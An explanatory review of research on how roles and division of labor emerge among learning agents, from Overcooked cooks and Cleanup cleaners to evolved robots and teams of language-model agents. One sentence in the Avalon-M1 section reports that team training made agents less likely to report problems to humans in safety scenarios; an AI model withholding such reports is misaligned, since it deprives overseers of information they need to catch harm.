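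A statistical model that used $S$ to predict whether a pair would specialize was right 74.2 percent of the time, about as often as always guessing "specialists" would have been. When the model predicted generalists, it was wrong more often than right.

The number of pots had a clearer effect. The average divergence was 0.77 with one pot and 0.57 with two, while extra bowls or serving counters made no significant difference. The average divergence also rose from 0.61 in the least crowded floor plans to 0.86 in the most crowded.

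The recipe also affected how specialized the cooks appeared, though perhaps partly because of how the measure works. Soups with a tomato averaged 0.82 and 0.77, compared with 0.56 to 0.65 for soups made only from onions. The measure counts picking up a tomato and picking up an onion as different actions, so two cooks look more specialized when one fetches a tomato and the other an onion than when both fetch onions, even though they do much the same work.

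Larger kitchens also produced more specialists, which crowding and the number of workstations did not explain. Mieczkowski and colleagues therefore kept every kitchen at five by five tiles in the second experiment. They varied the dividers, the number of pots and the number of onions per soup, and trained ten pairs for each combination. The share of specialists fell to 58 percent, and the correlation with $S$ strengthened to −0.67.

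The statistical model now classified 90.9 percent of its test cases correctly. The test set was probably tiny, since 90.9 percent is 10 out of 11 and the other accuracy figures also fit a set of 11. The floor plan had little effect except in kitchens with one long divider, where the average divergence was 0.75, compared with 0.30 to 0.40 in the other five floor plans. The best evidence again comes from varying the number of pots, because adding a second pot lowered the average divergence from 0.68 to 0.28.

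Both experiments recorded what the cooks learned to do, but neither compared a pair of specialists with a pair of generalists in the same kitchen, so they don't show that specializing was faster. Keeping the best of several pairs makes it more likely that specializing was faster, but only if at least one of those pairs had found the best strategy.

### Specialists where generalists would be faster

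The third experiment suggests that pairs often miss it. Mieczkowski and colleagues enlarged a kitchen in steps by adding space the cooks had no use for, so the best strategy stayed the same in all seven sizes. In half of the runs the cooks could explore the added space, and in the other half it only made their observations larger. The table compares the smallest kitchen with the largest.

| Soup | Added space | Average divergence | Average reward |
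|---|---|---|---|
| One onion | Open to the cooks | 0.75 → 1.00 | 24.8 → 24.3 |
| One onion | Closed off | 0.75 → 0.58 | 24.8 → 26.3 |
| Three onions | Open to the cooks | 0.31 → 0.75 | 13.7 → 6.7 |
| Three onions | Closed off | 0.31 → 0.71 | 13.7 → 6.5 |

For three-onion soup, the best strategy was for both cooks to do everything. But in the largest kitchens, pairs mostly divided the work, and they earned about half as much as pairs in the smallest kitchen. For one-onion soup, a larger kitchen made no significant difference to the reward.

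The results only partly support Mieczkowski and colleagues' conclusion that cooks specialize more as the space grows, even if the part they can explore stays the same. When the added space was closed off, the divergence for three-onion soup jumped to 0.99 in the second-smallest kitchen and then varied between 0.48 and 0.89 in the larger ones, with no steady trend.

Their explanation is that specialists have less to learn. A cook that handles only bowls needs to learn only a few routes and workstations, so a pair may find a workable split long before each cook can make a whole soup alone. After that, a cook that tried to do everything would probably deliver less at first, and training would push it back to its old job.

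Some of these cooks may have failed to learn the rest of the work. In the largest kitchens, two of the ten three-onion pairs did nothing that counted toward the measure when the extra space was open, and five of ten when it was closed. With so many failures, some of the other pairs probably included a cook that had learned only one or two steps, which would also raise the divergence.

In either case, we can't conclude that dividing a task was efficient just because a trained team divided it. We also need to know what a good team of generalists would have earned on the same task. Mieczkowski and colleagues knew this only because they designed the larger kitchens to have the same best strategy as the smallest one. Their model assumes that all agents are equally capable and leaves out the extra coordination that larger teams need. The formula works for any number of agents, but they tested it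 only on pairs.

### Too many cleaners

In Overcooked, both cooks belong to the same team. Radke and colleagues used Cleanup to test different ways of sharing rewards among six agents. The six formed one team, two teams of three, three teams of two, or no teams. Agents shared rewards only with their teammates, but all six used the same river and orchard.

Agents without teams did badly. In one typical run, five waited in the orchard for apples while one cleaned. With teams of two or three, the group usually settled on two cleaners and four pickers, which earned the most. When all six were on one team, four usually cleaned and two picked, though in two of the eight training runs they split evenly.

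When all six agents share all rewards, four of them clean, although each agent would earn more if two of those four picked apples instead. A conflict of interest therefore can't explain why they didn't learn the better division.

Radke, Larson and Brecht (2023), in *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning*, found that a little self-interest helped. They trained each agent on a reward weighted 80 percent to the group average and 20 percent to its own reward, equivalent to setting OpenAI's team spirit to 0.8. The usual split changed from four cleaners and two pickers to two cleaners and four pickers, and the average reward per episode rose 33 percent, from 230.3 to 305.5.

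This might work because the mixture gives an agent more reward for the apples it picks itself. Under full sharing, an agent that picks an apple gets 1/6 of a point, or about 0.17. With the mixture it gets $0.2+0.8/6\approx0.33$, twice as much, so a cleaner that enters the orchard is more likely to discover that picking earns a reward. Each of the others still gets about 0.13 points for that apple, enough to keep two agents cleaning.

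Too much self-interest brings the original conflict back. In teams of two, agents earned an average of 299.4 when 20 percent of their reward was their own and the rest was the team's, but 249.8 when 40 percent was their own. In Radke and colleagues' example of the 40 percent setting, only one of the three teams had both a full-time cleaner and a full-time picker.

### Why larger teams duplicate work

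The group always had six members in these experiments, but Radke, Larson and colleagues (2023) varied its size in *Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams*, with all the agents on one team. The average reward was highest for teams of two and four, in which half the members cleaned and half picked. In teams of three, two cleaned and only one picked.

The two cleaners in a team of four also divided the river, one taking the upper half and the other the lower half. A team of six had three cleaners, but two mostly cleaned the same stretch, so having a third cleaner added few apples for the pickers to collect.

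Radke and colleagues explain this with two opposing effects of team size. A lone agent gets no reward while it is at the river, but a cleaner with teammates in the orchard receives a share of their apples as it works. With more teammates, it is more likely that one of them is picking an apple at that moment, which helps the cleaner learn that cleaning is worthwhile.

But as the team grows, each agent's own actions have less effect on the reward. Suppose the teammates' rewards vary independently, each with standard deviation $\sigma$. In a team of $n$, an agent that picks an apple raises the team average by $1/n$, while chance differences in what the others collect move it by about $\sigma\sqrt{n-1}/n$. The ratio of the two is

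$$\frac{1}{\sigma\sqrt{n-1}}.$$

It is $1/\sigma$ in a pair but only about $0.45/\sigma$ in a team of six. A redundant cleaner receives roughly the same reward whether it cleans, picks or wanders, so the reward gives it little reason to change its behavior. Radke and colleagues prove that the information in the reward shrinks toward zero as the team grows without limit. They also find that agents in larger Cleanup teams acted more randomly, which fits this explanation.

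Average reward alone would be weak evidence, because six agents sharing an orchard no larger than before may each get fewer apples however well they coordinate. A simpler game avoids this problem. Its agents move among four places, where visiting one unlocks a reward at another and the other two do nothing. Every agent at the rewarding place can collect, and Radke and colleagues compared each team with the best possible result for its size. A lone agent reached 25 percent of that best result, and a pair reached 67 percent. Pairs also came closest to the best division of visits, while larger teams went to the unlocking place too often and the rewarding place not often enough. This imbalance looks very much like the surplus of cleaners in Cleanup.

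The agents in all three studies learned independently, each from its own observations and its share of the reward. Methods such as value decomposition are designed to give agents more information about their own contributions, and they might allow larger teams to divide the work properly. *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (2026) reports that small language models also split into cleaners and pickers after training on Cleanup.

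### Paying others to do unpaid jobs

Groups can also fill jobs that earn no reward without sharing all their rewards, by rewarding or penalizing one another. *The emergence of division of labor through decentralized social sanctioning* (Yaman, Leibo and colleagues, 2022) simulates individuals on a grid who repeatedly choose a role. Each usually picks the role that has been most rewarding so far and occasionally tries another. In one of the two games, they maintain a settlement as foragers, hunters, cleaners or soldiers. Hunting earns more than foraging, but only if enough neighbors also hunt. Cleaners remove waste and soldiers prevent theft, but neither role earns anything.

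Individuals that pursued only their own payoff all became foragers, so nobody cleaned or defended the settlement. In the other game, which involved herding on a shared pasture, they all grazed greedily and soon used up the grass.

Yaman and colleagues then added norms that specify how much someone in one role gives to or takes from a neighbor in another. In one version of the settlement game, hunters take 2.28 units from foragers and give 0.57 to cleaners and 0.42 to soldiers. These rules make it worthwhile to hunt, clean and defend, and the learners filled all the roles the settlement needed. Of all the groups of learners, those with norms came closest to the best result found by a direct search for role assignments.

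The comparison also included individuals that tried to maximize the average payoff of themselves and their neighbors. They did better than selfish individuals but worse than the groups with norms. Credit assignment may explain that shortfall too. An agent that shares its neighbors' payoffs has a reward that depends on everything they do, whereas a norm rewards a cleaner specifically for cleaning.

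The norms came from a computer search rather than from the individuals. The search changed the norms at random and kept the changes that raised the group's average payoff, with a small penalty for each additional rule. No individual could refuse to pay or punish. The learners were selfish, but a score for the whole group still determined which roles were rewarded. In two versions of the pasture game, only 4 of 30 and 7 of 30 search attempts produced norms that preserved the grass.

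### Robots on a slope

In the Cleanup experiments, each agent had to learn what its own actions contributed to the shared reward. Robots with identical controllers can avoid this problem if an evolutionary algorithm keeps or discards their controller based on the team's score, because this doesn't require measuring each robot's contribution.

In *Evolution of Self-Organized Task Specialization in Robot Swarms*, Ferrante, Turgut and colleagues (2015) had teams of four simulated robots carry objects to a nest, either on a slope or on flat ground. In the slope version, the objects lay at the top, and the robots climbed at a tenth of their normal speed. A robot could drop an object at the top and let it slide down to a storage area called the cache.

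They first wrote three fixed strategies by hand and tested every mix of them. Droppers stay at the top and push objects down, collectors carry objects from the cache to the nest, and generalists do the whole trip. On the slope, two droppers and two collectors did best, bringing in 144 objects in 5,000 seconds. On flat ground, four generalists did best, with 120. The slope favored specialists because they didn't have to keep climbing it and gravity moved the objects part of the way.

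In the second experiment, the controllers evolved from simple behaviors such as moving toward a light, moving at random, picking up an object, and dropping it. The only score was the number of objects the team brought to the nest. In 13 of 22 evolutionary runs on the slope, the final teams passed most objects from one robot to another. On flat ground, no team did so. The best evolved team brought in 135 objects on average, not significantly fewer than the best handwritten mix did.

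Some of the other nine runs ended with generalists, although dividing the work would have been better. The reverse happened in the large kitchens, where cooks specialized although generalists would have earned more. An optimizer can apparently get stuck with either generalists or specialists when the other would do better.

The evolved robots had no fixed roles. In a typical trial, all four climbed the slope first, and within about 1,000 seconds two were dropping objects while the other two collected them. Robots at the top came down at random times. A robot near the cache took any object it met to the nest, but if it met none, it continued up the slope. More robots kept collecting when the cache was full, and they went back up when it was empty. Robots with identical controllers could thus divide the work without labels or messages. Ferrante and colleagues also tested one controller in a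 team of 20 robots in a larger arena. That team brought in 457 objects, compared with 103 for the team of four.

### What specialists cost to evolve

Specialists may eventually outperform generalists but still take more computing to develop, because each job needs its own controller. *On the Cost of Evolving Task Specialization in Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) compared generalists with groups of specialized droppers and collectors and found that the generalists performed better. If either the dropper or the collector works badly, the whole group brings in little. The best dropper did worst when paired with a collector that kept circling on one side of the cache, although that collector had scored as well as another when tested alone. The controllers had also evolved with only one robot in the arena, so they had no chance to adapt to a partner.

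Leopardi, Hamann and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Cost of Task Specialization in Evolutionary Multi-Robot Systems*, evolved controllers for robot teams and varied the team size and the evolution budget, measured in generations. Generalists could use the whole budget, while the two types of specialist, droppers and collectors, got half each. With two robots, generalists matched or beat specialists up to a budget of 1,000 generations. That limit was 300 generations with four robots, 100 with six and 30 with eight. Above these budgets, specialists led, and their lead was statistically clear at most budgets for four and eight robots but less consistent for two and six.

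Leopardi and colleagues don't explain why larger teams favor specialists so much sooner. Crowding among generalists on the slope is probably not the whole reason, because the number of objects per robot fell even faster for droppers and collectors than for generalists as their groups grew.

Here the designers had chosen the roles in advance. They scored droppers on the objects that reached the cache and collectors on those that reached the target, and assigned half of the robots to each job. But three of the generalist controllers for eight robots also produced an unplanned division of labor. Robots that started near the objects stayed there as droppers, and those that started near the cache or the target collected. These jobs were not lasting roles, because all the robots had the same network and no memory.

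## Roles in teams of language-model agents

Agents built on a large language model can share one network, as Leopardi and colleagues' robots did, but each works from its own long text, which may include a job description. A language model continues a text in *tokens*, each a word or part of a word. It becomes an agent when software carries out the commands it writes, such as running a program or sending a message, and adds the results to the text. The text an agent can use at any moment is its *context*.

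### One network, nine jobs

In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 120 billion weights to work as a small organization. One agent, the CEO, receives a task and can hire up to eight specialists, giving each a title, such as "Data Engineer", and a job description. The specialists work in parallel, share files and post on a message board, and the CEO can hire and fire while the work goes on.

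All nine agents use the same weights, $\theta$. An agent with context $c_t$ takes action $a_t$ with probability

$$\pi(a_t\mid\theta,c_t),$$

so apart from chance, only its context can make one specialist act differently from another. At first the contexts differ mainly in the job description. Later, a tester's context fills up with failed tests and a builder's with code, which probably keeps each of them at its own kind of work. The contexts end with the task. A specialist can therefore keep a job for several hours, but no specialist lasts from one task to the next. Training changes only how the network writes job descriptions and how it carries them out.

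The team's reward is the sum of its members' rewards. The model attempts each task 16 times, and training compares each attempt's reward with the average of the 16. If a team did better than average, training makes everything its agents wrote more likely. The method does not assign credit to individual agents, so a specialist that did nothing useful in a successful team is reinforced as much as its teammates. These errors should partly cancel out because each update covers at least 200 groups of 16 attempts.

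A shared reward alone gives agents no reason to work in parallel, since one agent working for eight hours might earn as much as eight agents working for one. Zarov and colleagues therefore stopped each attempt after a set time and counted only what the team had earned by then. They raised this limit from two hours to just over five during training. They also penalized teams that hired fewer specialists than their budget allowed. Team size is therefore no evidence that the model found large teams useful, but the CEO was free to choose the jobs.

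### How the jobs changed

Zarov and colleagues sorted the specialists' titles into kinds of work and tracked the share of each kind over 200 training steps. The table gives the change in each share, in percentage points, on the training tasks and on tests held out from training.

| Kind of task | Training tasks | Held-out tests |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Building −25.8, verification +13.5, lead +11.5 | Building −7.7, verification +5.1, lead +4.8 |
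| Science | Research −14.3 | Research −17.7, writing +9.3, verification +9.0 |
| Online research | Research −10.9, verification +6.4 | Research −11.5, verification +7.4, writing +5.5 |
| Business | Risk +5.8, building −4.2, execution −2.3 | Strategy and planning +7.2 |

The CEOs learned to hire fewer agents for the main work and more to check it. In software, this shift appeared in all 15 training environments and on the held-out tests, where it was less than half as large. The evidence for business is weaker because the rise in risk roles comes from only three simulations, and on the held-out tests the CEOs shifted toward strategy and planning instead.

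The longer time limit may explain some of the change during training, because a team with five hours has more to check than a team with two. The held-out tests are better evidence that the model itself had changed, since earlier and later versions worked on the same tasks.

In software teams, lead engineers worked differently from other specialists, although a title could change without any change in the work. Leads ran twice as many commands that produced work as other specialists did, and spent 6.5 percent of their commands on coordination, compared with 31 percent for the rest. Their teammates read the lead's record of work 15 times as often as one another's. The title "lead" is slightly misleading, because the lead does most of the building while the others test and review it.

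The CEOs' opening plans changed in the same direction. Early in training, 71 percent of plans for building software from scratch gave each specialist a different component, and by the end only 36 percent did. Plans with one main builder and supporting testers and reviewers rose from 22 to 49 percent. Early teams mostly divided the labor among several builders doing similar work, while later teams more often divided it into different kinds of work, perhaps because builders who change the same program get in each other's way.

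Across all tasks, the share of teams in which at least one agent reviewed another's work rose from 40 to 67 percent. In one case, a test engineer traced a failing test to a teammate's function and suggested a fix, which the teammate made. Reviewers also made mistakes. One told a teammate that a ring of four carbon atoms had three, and the teammate had to point out that the reviewer's correction was wrong.

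### More computation or better teamwork?

With up to eight hires, the trained model scored higher than a single agent on 12 of 16 tests, and its average over all 16 was 3.6 points higher. But on most tests, the team produced four to eight times as many tokens. Zarov and colleagues therefore added two comparisons. In one, a single agent had to keep working until it had written as many tokens as the team. In the other, eight agents attempted the task separately, and another copy of the model chose one of their answers. The table shows scores in percent for four of the tests.

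| Test | One agent | One agent, as many tokens as the team | Eight separate attempts | Team of up to eight hires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical proofs | 23.8 | 38.8 | 34.8 | 39.0 |
| Professional work | 21.4 | 33.0 | 25.2 | 37.0 |
| Finding facts online | 19.3 | 20.7 | 35.8 | 28.0 |
| Command-line tasks | 48.3 | 42.7 | 49.4 | 41.6 |

On the 11 tests where the team beat the single agent, the extra tokens alone accounted for about four fifths of the gain. Over all 14 tests with both comparisons, the team's average lead over eight separate attempts was less than a point. Most of the improvement therefore came from more computation, not from the division of labor.

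The benefit in speed is clearer. On average, a single agent writing as many tokens as the team took about three times as long as the team, and eight separate attempts took 1.8 times as long. One mathematical proof took the single agent 132 minutes and the team 48. These times assume a fixed writing speed, so they exclude delays from busy computers and are not actual elapsed times.

Larger teams spent a larger share of their time on coordination, as Becker and Murphy's model assumes. On long tasks, coordination rose from 12 percent of working time with one specialist to 30 percent with eight. On mathematical proofs, the team with up to four hires scored highest, at 45.2 percent, compared with 39.0 percent for the team with up to eight. Within the same team size, attempts with either very little or a great deal of coordination earned less than average.

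None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the roles. The eight separate agents lacked job descriptions, but they also lacked a message board and any way to share the work. A more direct test would keep the board and give all eight specialists the same general job description. If the team did just as well, the roles would have added little.

Training also made the agents less likely to report problems to humans in two of three safety scenarios, although they almost always refused to take part in the harm.

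### Who assigned the roles?

Each specialist starts with a job description, so its role is assigned to it, as in a scripted team. But a copy of the same network wrote that description, and the team's reward determined which kinds of description became more common. Nobody at General Reasoning decided that a software team should have more testers. The way of assigning roles was therefore at least partly learned.

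It is harder to tell how much of this was learned. The designers imposed the CEO role and required the CEO to assign titles. Before the training on team rewards, the model had learned from vast amounts of human text and from 38,374 examples written by another language model. It had probably read about lead engineers and testers many times, so the reward may have selected familiar human jobs instead of producing new ones. Zarov and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

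One reported team formed a hierarchy without being trained on a collective reward. Anthropic gave a hundred copies of its model Claude Opus 5.5 only a way to send messages. On a task that involved writing computer-checkable proofs, a dozen of them became sub-leads between the lead agent and the rest. On another task, the same model formed no such layer. A middle layer is therefore not enough to show that agents learned from a collective reward. Its timing during training is better evidence, since lead engineers made up about 1 percent of hires for the first 80 training steps and 11 percent by the end.

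### Cleaners and eaters without job descriptions

*Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* trained seven agents to play Cleanup without giving them job titles. Every agent learned from the total number of apples the team ate. The agents shared one language model with about 4 billion weights, but each had its own *adapter*, a small set of additional weights. Training changed only the adapters, so any lasting difference between the agents could be in their weights, unlike in Avalon-M1.

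The model could not play the game at first. When it had to choose single movements, it fired the cleaning beam in 96 percent of its decisions, often with no waste in front of it, and never turned around. The researchers therefore gave it a menu of larger actions, such as eating a particular apple, cleaning a particular patch or going to the river. Ordinary code worked out the route and hid any action that was currently impossible.

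After training, three agents ate apples, three cleaned and ate none, and the seventh barely moved. The table shows the results of changing one part of the method at a time.

| Version | Apples per episode | Behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Separate adapters, menu | 93.3 | Three eaters, three cleaners, one nearly still |
| One shared adapter, menu | 0.1 | All much alike |
| Separate adapters, actions written freely | 59.7 | All eat, and the main eater changes between episodes |
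| Separate adapters, single movements | 0 | Nearly always the same action |
| No training, menu | 0 | – |

When the agents wrote their actions freely, they could request the same kinds of action as on the menu, but also impossible ones. They formed no stable roles, and their results varied widely between episodes. At least one agent must have cleaned, since apples don't grow beside a dirty river, so these agents probably divided the labor without specializing. The menu offered cleaning and eating as ready-made choices, which makes it easier for an agent to settle on one, even though the menu didn't assign any agent to clean.

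The shared adapter failed even though the agents were in different places and the prompts quoted in the paper begin with the agent's number. Tessera and colleagues' labeled agents had similar trouble with parameter sharing. Avalon-M1, however, handles many jobs with one set of weights. Its agents get a full job description instead of a number, and its model is about 30 times as large, so comparing it with the shared-adapter study doesn't show which difference matters. Giving the small agents written job descriptions while keeping the shared adapter would help separate the effect of the descriptions from that of model size.

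The Cleanup scores are averages over 20 episodes, but each version in the table was trained only once. Agents using the full method also earned apples in five runs with each of four small models. But the researchers checked only one run to see which agents became cleaners and which became eaters, so we don't know how often the same three-to-three split appears.

### Testing each cook alone

The same method trained pairs of cooks in two Overcooked kitchens. In Asymmetric Advantages, where each cook can reach everything needed for a soup, a pair delivered 6.8 soups per episode on average. One cook did most of the work, even though the score suggests good teamwork. It chose to load onions 69 percent of the time and also handled the later steps, while the other chose to wait 72 percent of the time. Neither put anything on a counter for the other to pick up.

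To test whether the cooks depended on each other, the researchers put each one in the kitchen alone. One delivered four soups and the other two, so both had learned the whole task and neither needed a partner. The paper calls the second cook an idler, which may be slightly too strong. The pair delivered more soups than either cook did alone, so the cook that mostly waited may still have contributed a few. Alternatively, the better cook may have done worse alone because it had never trained without a partner.

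In Forced Coordination, one cook can reach the onions and dishes while the other can reach the pots and the serving counter. Trained pairs delivered 7.57 soups on average, and each cook alone delivered none. Pairs of the untrained model also delivered none, so training had taught the cooks to pass things across the counter between them.

The lone cook's result of zero is weak evidence about training, because the layout alone makes the cooks depend on each other. Testing specialists alone would be more informative in a kitchen where each cook can reach everything. If neither cook in a pair could deliver a soup alone there, training would have taught each of them only part of the job. The pairs in Mieczkowski and colleagues' large kitchens would be good candidates for this test, since some of those cooks may never have learned the rest of the work.

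### Groups that never trained together

Some language-model agents take on different roles without any change to their weights, and often without a reward. *LangMARL* (2026) is an intermediate case, because its agents improve over repeated rounds of feedback. Two coding agents began as equals, and within five rounds one mostly wrote code while the other reviewed and refined it. This is weak evidence that a shared reward alone leads to roles, because the feedback included a separate judgment of each agent's contribution. Replacing these separate judgments with one shared reward clearly lowered performance in two games, Overcooked-AI and Pistonball.

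Dochkina (2026), in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, let untrained agents choose their own roles for tasks such as planning a security upgrade. In one set-up, the agents took turns, and each saw what the earlier ones had finished before picking a role or skipping the task. In another, all the agents chose at once, knowing only which roles agents had taken in earlier tasks, and they often picked the same roles as each other. Another language model judged the results on a scale from 0.25 to 1. Teams of eight agents scored 0.72 when they took turns, 0.64 when a central coordinator assigned the roles, and 0.50 when they all chose at once.

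A fixed order can break the symmetry between otherwise identical agents, because each can see more finished work than the one before it. It also lets later agents build on that work, so the higher score may not come from better-matched roles. Eight agents chose new roles for each task and used 5,006 different role names during the experiment, though some of these names may describe much the same work.

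Results also depend on the model. In a different set-up, letting agents choose their own roles raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score by 3.5 percent over fixed roles but lowered GLM-5's by 9.6 percent. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) also found that signs of coordination in untrained groups vary between models.

Agents don't always divide the labor when they can see a teammate's work. In *Beyond Division of Labor*, Yang, Thakur and colleagues (2026) started with teams of a planner, an executor and a reviewer that took turns on mathematics problems. They then replaced the role instructions with the same prompt for all three agents, and the division of labor largely disappeared. That prompt asked every agent for its best current answer, which encourages each of them to solve the whole problem, whereas Dochkina's agents had to pick a role. A single mathematics problem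 is probably also harder to split up than a security plan.

Dividing the work into roles did not make teams' first answers more accurate, and teams without roles were better at correcting wrong ones. Only the third agent could submit an answer to an outside checker, which replied with a hint if the answer was wrong. In teams with roles, the reviewer often held answers back, so the team got fewer hints. When Yang and colleagues kept the roles but forced one model's teams to submit in every round, the share of wrong first answers that they later corrected rose from 20 to 61 percent. Roles can affect a team's results by determining who makes which decisions, as well as who does which work.

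Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, compared assigned and self-chosen work by giving teams of one to five identical agents 20 programming subtasks. When the researchers assigned the subtasks in advance, teams sped up most on tasks with many independent parts, as Amdahl's law predicts. Under this law, five agents can be at most 3.6 times as fast as one if 90 percent of the work can run in parallel, and at most 1.2 times as fast if only 20 percent can. Agents that chose their own subtasks made conflicting changes and spent time on messages. They could divide the work, but they had no training that might have taught them to do so with fewer conflicts and messages.

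The most stable roles in an untrained group appeared in a simulated village, where 18 agents produced three kinds of goods over 30 rounds (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies*). In each round, the agents discussed who should make what, and then each decided how to split its own labor. Nobody assigned them jobs, but they soon settled into a stable division of labor. A score for how fixed this division had become leveled off at 0.972 when the agents had balanced skills. When each group was better at making one of the goods, the score rose faster and leveled off at 0.985.

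The village with balanced skills is more interesting because built-in abilities can't explain who made what. The agents were still not interchangeable, since twelve of them belonged to one of two families that Ji and colleagues had set up in advance. They also didn't fully share a reward, because each community pooled its goods and divided them according to its members' preferences, and each agent then judged the outcome by what it received.

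It's also unclear whether specializing helped the village. An agent's benefit depended on whichever good it had least of, so neglecting one of the three would have reduced that benefit. But if output grows in proportion to labor, agents with balanced skills could have produced as much by each making all three goods, as in Amir and colleagues' example with divisible effort. The agents may have kept their jobs because they had already agreed on them, rather than because specializing benefited them.

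## Tests of what agents know about their teammates

Teammates can keep out of each other's way while knowing very little about one another, so we can't infer how much they know from a smooth division of labor.

A division of labor has at least four possible explanations. An agent may have a fixed habit, such as always serving the soup. It may react to traces of other agents' work, for example by skipping a box that a teammate has already locked. It may predict a teammate's next action from where the teammate is and how it is moving. Or it may have learned what a particular teammate is good at or trying to do. Only the last two involve a *partner model*, which is information inside an agent about a teammate's abilities, intentions or likely actions.

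Replacing the partner mid-task can help distinguish these explanations. Suppose a cook serves soup while its partner quickly supplies the onions, and then a much slower one replaces that partner.

| What guides the cook | What it does after the switch |
|---|---|
| A fixed habit | Keeps waiting to serve, so the team makes less soup for the rest of the episode |
| Traces of the partner's work | Fetches onions whenever it finds the pot short of them |
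| A prediction of the partner's next action | Fetches onions when the partner seems to be heading elsewhere, but misjudges a partner that moves in unfamiliar ways |
| A model of the partner's abilities | Waits too long at first, then regularly takes over some of the onion work before the pot runs short |

A stricter test would compare two moments when the kitchen looks identical but the partner has behaved differently beforehand. A cook guided only by what it currently sees would act the same way in both. To act differently, it would have to remember what the partner had done.

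### Favorite landmarks

Agents may rely on habits even when they can see one another. In *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?*, Matiisen, Labash and colleagues (2018) trained three agents to cover three landmarks without colliding. Each agent observed the positions of the landmarks and the other agents but had no memory.

The agents developed favorite landmarks. In one training run, the team covered all three landmarks in 48 percent of episodes, and in 99 percent of those, agent 3 took landmark 3. The researchers then replaced two agents with scripted ones that each always went to a fixed landmark, leaving one landmark free. Agent 3 completed the set in 78 percent of episodes when landmark 3 was free, but in only 5 or 2 percent when it was one of the other two. Agent 3 could see that a scripted agent was at its favorite landmark, but it had not learned to go elsewhere.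 Agent 1 was a little more flexible, succeeding 65 percent of the time when its favorite was free, 42 percent when its second choice was free and 3 percent when landmark 3 was free.

Researchers often test what information an agent holds with a *probe*, a small predictor trained on the agent's internal activity. A probe of these agents could ignore that activity and still be almost always right, for example by always answering "landmark 3" for agent 3. Matiisen and colleagues therefore probed agents from a different training method, which shuffled the agents' order in every episode so that none could rely on the others' habits. These agents did about as well with scripted teammates as with one another. A probe trained on the first layer of one agent's network was 50 to 70 percent accurate at predicting where each of the others would end up, compared with 33 percent for guessing.

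The probe did better than chance even at the first step of an episode. Since the networks had no memory, the information must have come from the current scene, perhaps from which landmark each agent was nearest to. This is evidence that the networks predicted their teammates' goals, but not that they built a model from a teammate's past behavior. Probes that used the raw observations did worse, and Matiisen and colleagues conclude that the network had learned to make its teammates' goals more explicit. They don't report the same test on an untrained network, whose first layer might also make distances easier for a simple probe to pick up.

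### Partners with different abilities

Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, tested whether agents learn what their partners are good at. They trained an agent in Overcooked-AI with partners that differed in how fast they prepared ingredients and served soup. Each partner had to pause between actions for a set number of steps, which could differ between the two subtasks. The pauses were 1, 2, 3, 4, 7 or 9 steps in training and 0, 2, 3, 8 or 10 in the tests, so most test partners had at least one speed that the agent had not encountered in training.

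The agent had a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next. It had no component for modeling partners and no reward for predicting them. Its reward came from the soups the team delivered, plus a shrinking bonus for useful actions early in training. At every step, it could tell its partner which subtask to work on. To do this well, it had to work out the partner's speeds from experience.

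The researchers compared this agent with three others. One had no memory, another had a memory but trained with a single, unchanging partner, and the third met the full range of partners but could not direct them. The third agent's partners switched subtasks halfway through so that it could still learn how fast they were at both.

In the first experiment, the main agent earned more in five small kitchens than either the agent without memory or the one trained with a single partner. It was also better at giving partners the subtask they did faster.

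Mon-Williams and colleagues then trained probes to read a partner's speeds from the agent's memory. They used 46 partners in five kitchens, with 20 episodes for each combination. At the start of an episode, the probes did no better than ones trained on random numbers. They became more accurate as the agent spent time with its partner, as we would expect if the agent was gathering information.

The probes were most accurate for the main agent and least accurate for the agent that could not direct its partners. That agent met the same variety of partners as the main agent, yet it held less information about them than even the agent that had trained with only one partner. Meeting varied partners was therefore not enough. Mon-Williams and colleagues conclude that partner models develop when an agent can influence who does what.

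Part of this difference may arise because an agent that directs its partners well keeps fast servers serving, so a probe could infer something about a partner's speed just from the job the partner has been doing. When partners change jobs on a fixed schedule, a probe can't infer their speed from their jobs. The main agent must have learned something about its partners to assign them well, but it may have known less about them than the probe results suggest. The researchers also tested the probes on new episodes with the same partners, not on partners that were new to the probes.

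In the second experiment, the partner changed at a random point in half of the training episodes. Each test lasted 600 steps. The first partner was fast at preparing ingredients, and at step 300 a partner that was fast at serving replaced it. In all three kitchens tested, soup production recovered after the switch. The agent mostly had the first partner prepare ingredients and the second serve. After the switch, the agent's memory came to resemble its memory in episodes spent entirely with the second kind of partner.

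A fixed habit can't explain this recovery, but the agent may have been tracking the work instead of the partner, using a rule such as "if ingredients are arriving slowly, give the partner the other job." One could test this by keeping the same partner and making the ingredients harder to reach. The agent had also practiced with mid-episode switches, so the experiment doesn't show that an agent without such practice would adapt.

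In the third experiment, the agent was "blind": it could not see the kitchen and received only its own position, its direction and what it was holding. Its partner's role was always to prepare ingredients, but the researchers made partners act at random between 0 and 100 percent of the time, so some were much more reliable than others. The blind agent delivered an average of 9.43 soups per episode, compared with 5.8 for a blind agent trained with a single partner and 1.08 for one without memory.

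The agent without memory is a poor comparison, because an agent that can neither see nor remember the kitchen would struggle with any partner. The difference between 9.43 and 5.8 is better evidence of adaptation. The blind agent can only have learned about its partner indirectly, for instance from whether a soup was ready when it arrived with a bowl. The changes a partner makes to the environment can therefore help an agent form a model of that partner, as well as let it coordinate without one.

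### When a partner model is useful

Whether an agent learns about its partner may depend on how much that knowledge increases the team's reward. Suppose half of all partners are better at preparing ingredients and half are better at serving. The team makes 10 soups if the partner has its better job and 6 if it doesn't. An agent that always assigns the same job will average $(10+6)/2=8$ soups. An agent that quickly recognizes what each partner is good at can average nearly 10, so knowing the partner is worth up to 2 soups.

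If the agent always has the same partner, it can learn the right assignment once and make 10 soups without recognizing its partner. If it can't change who does what, it will average 8 soups however much it knows about its partner. In both cases, the team reward gives it no reason to build a partner model.

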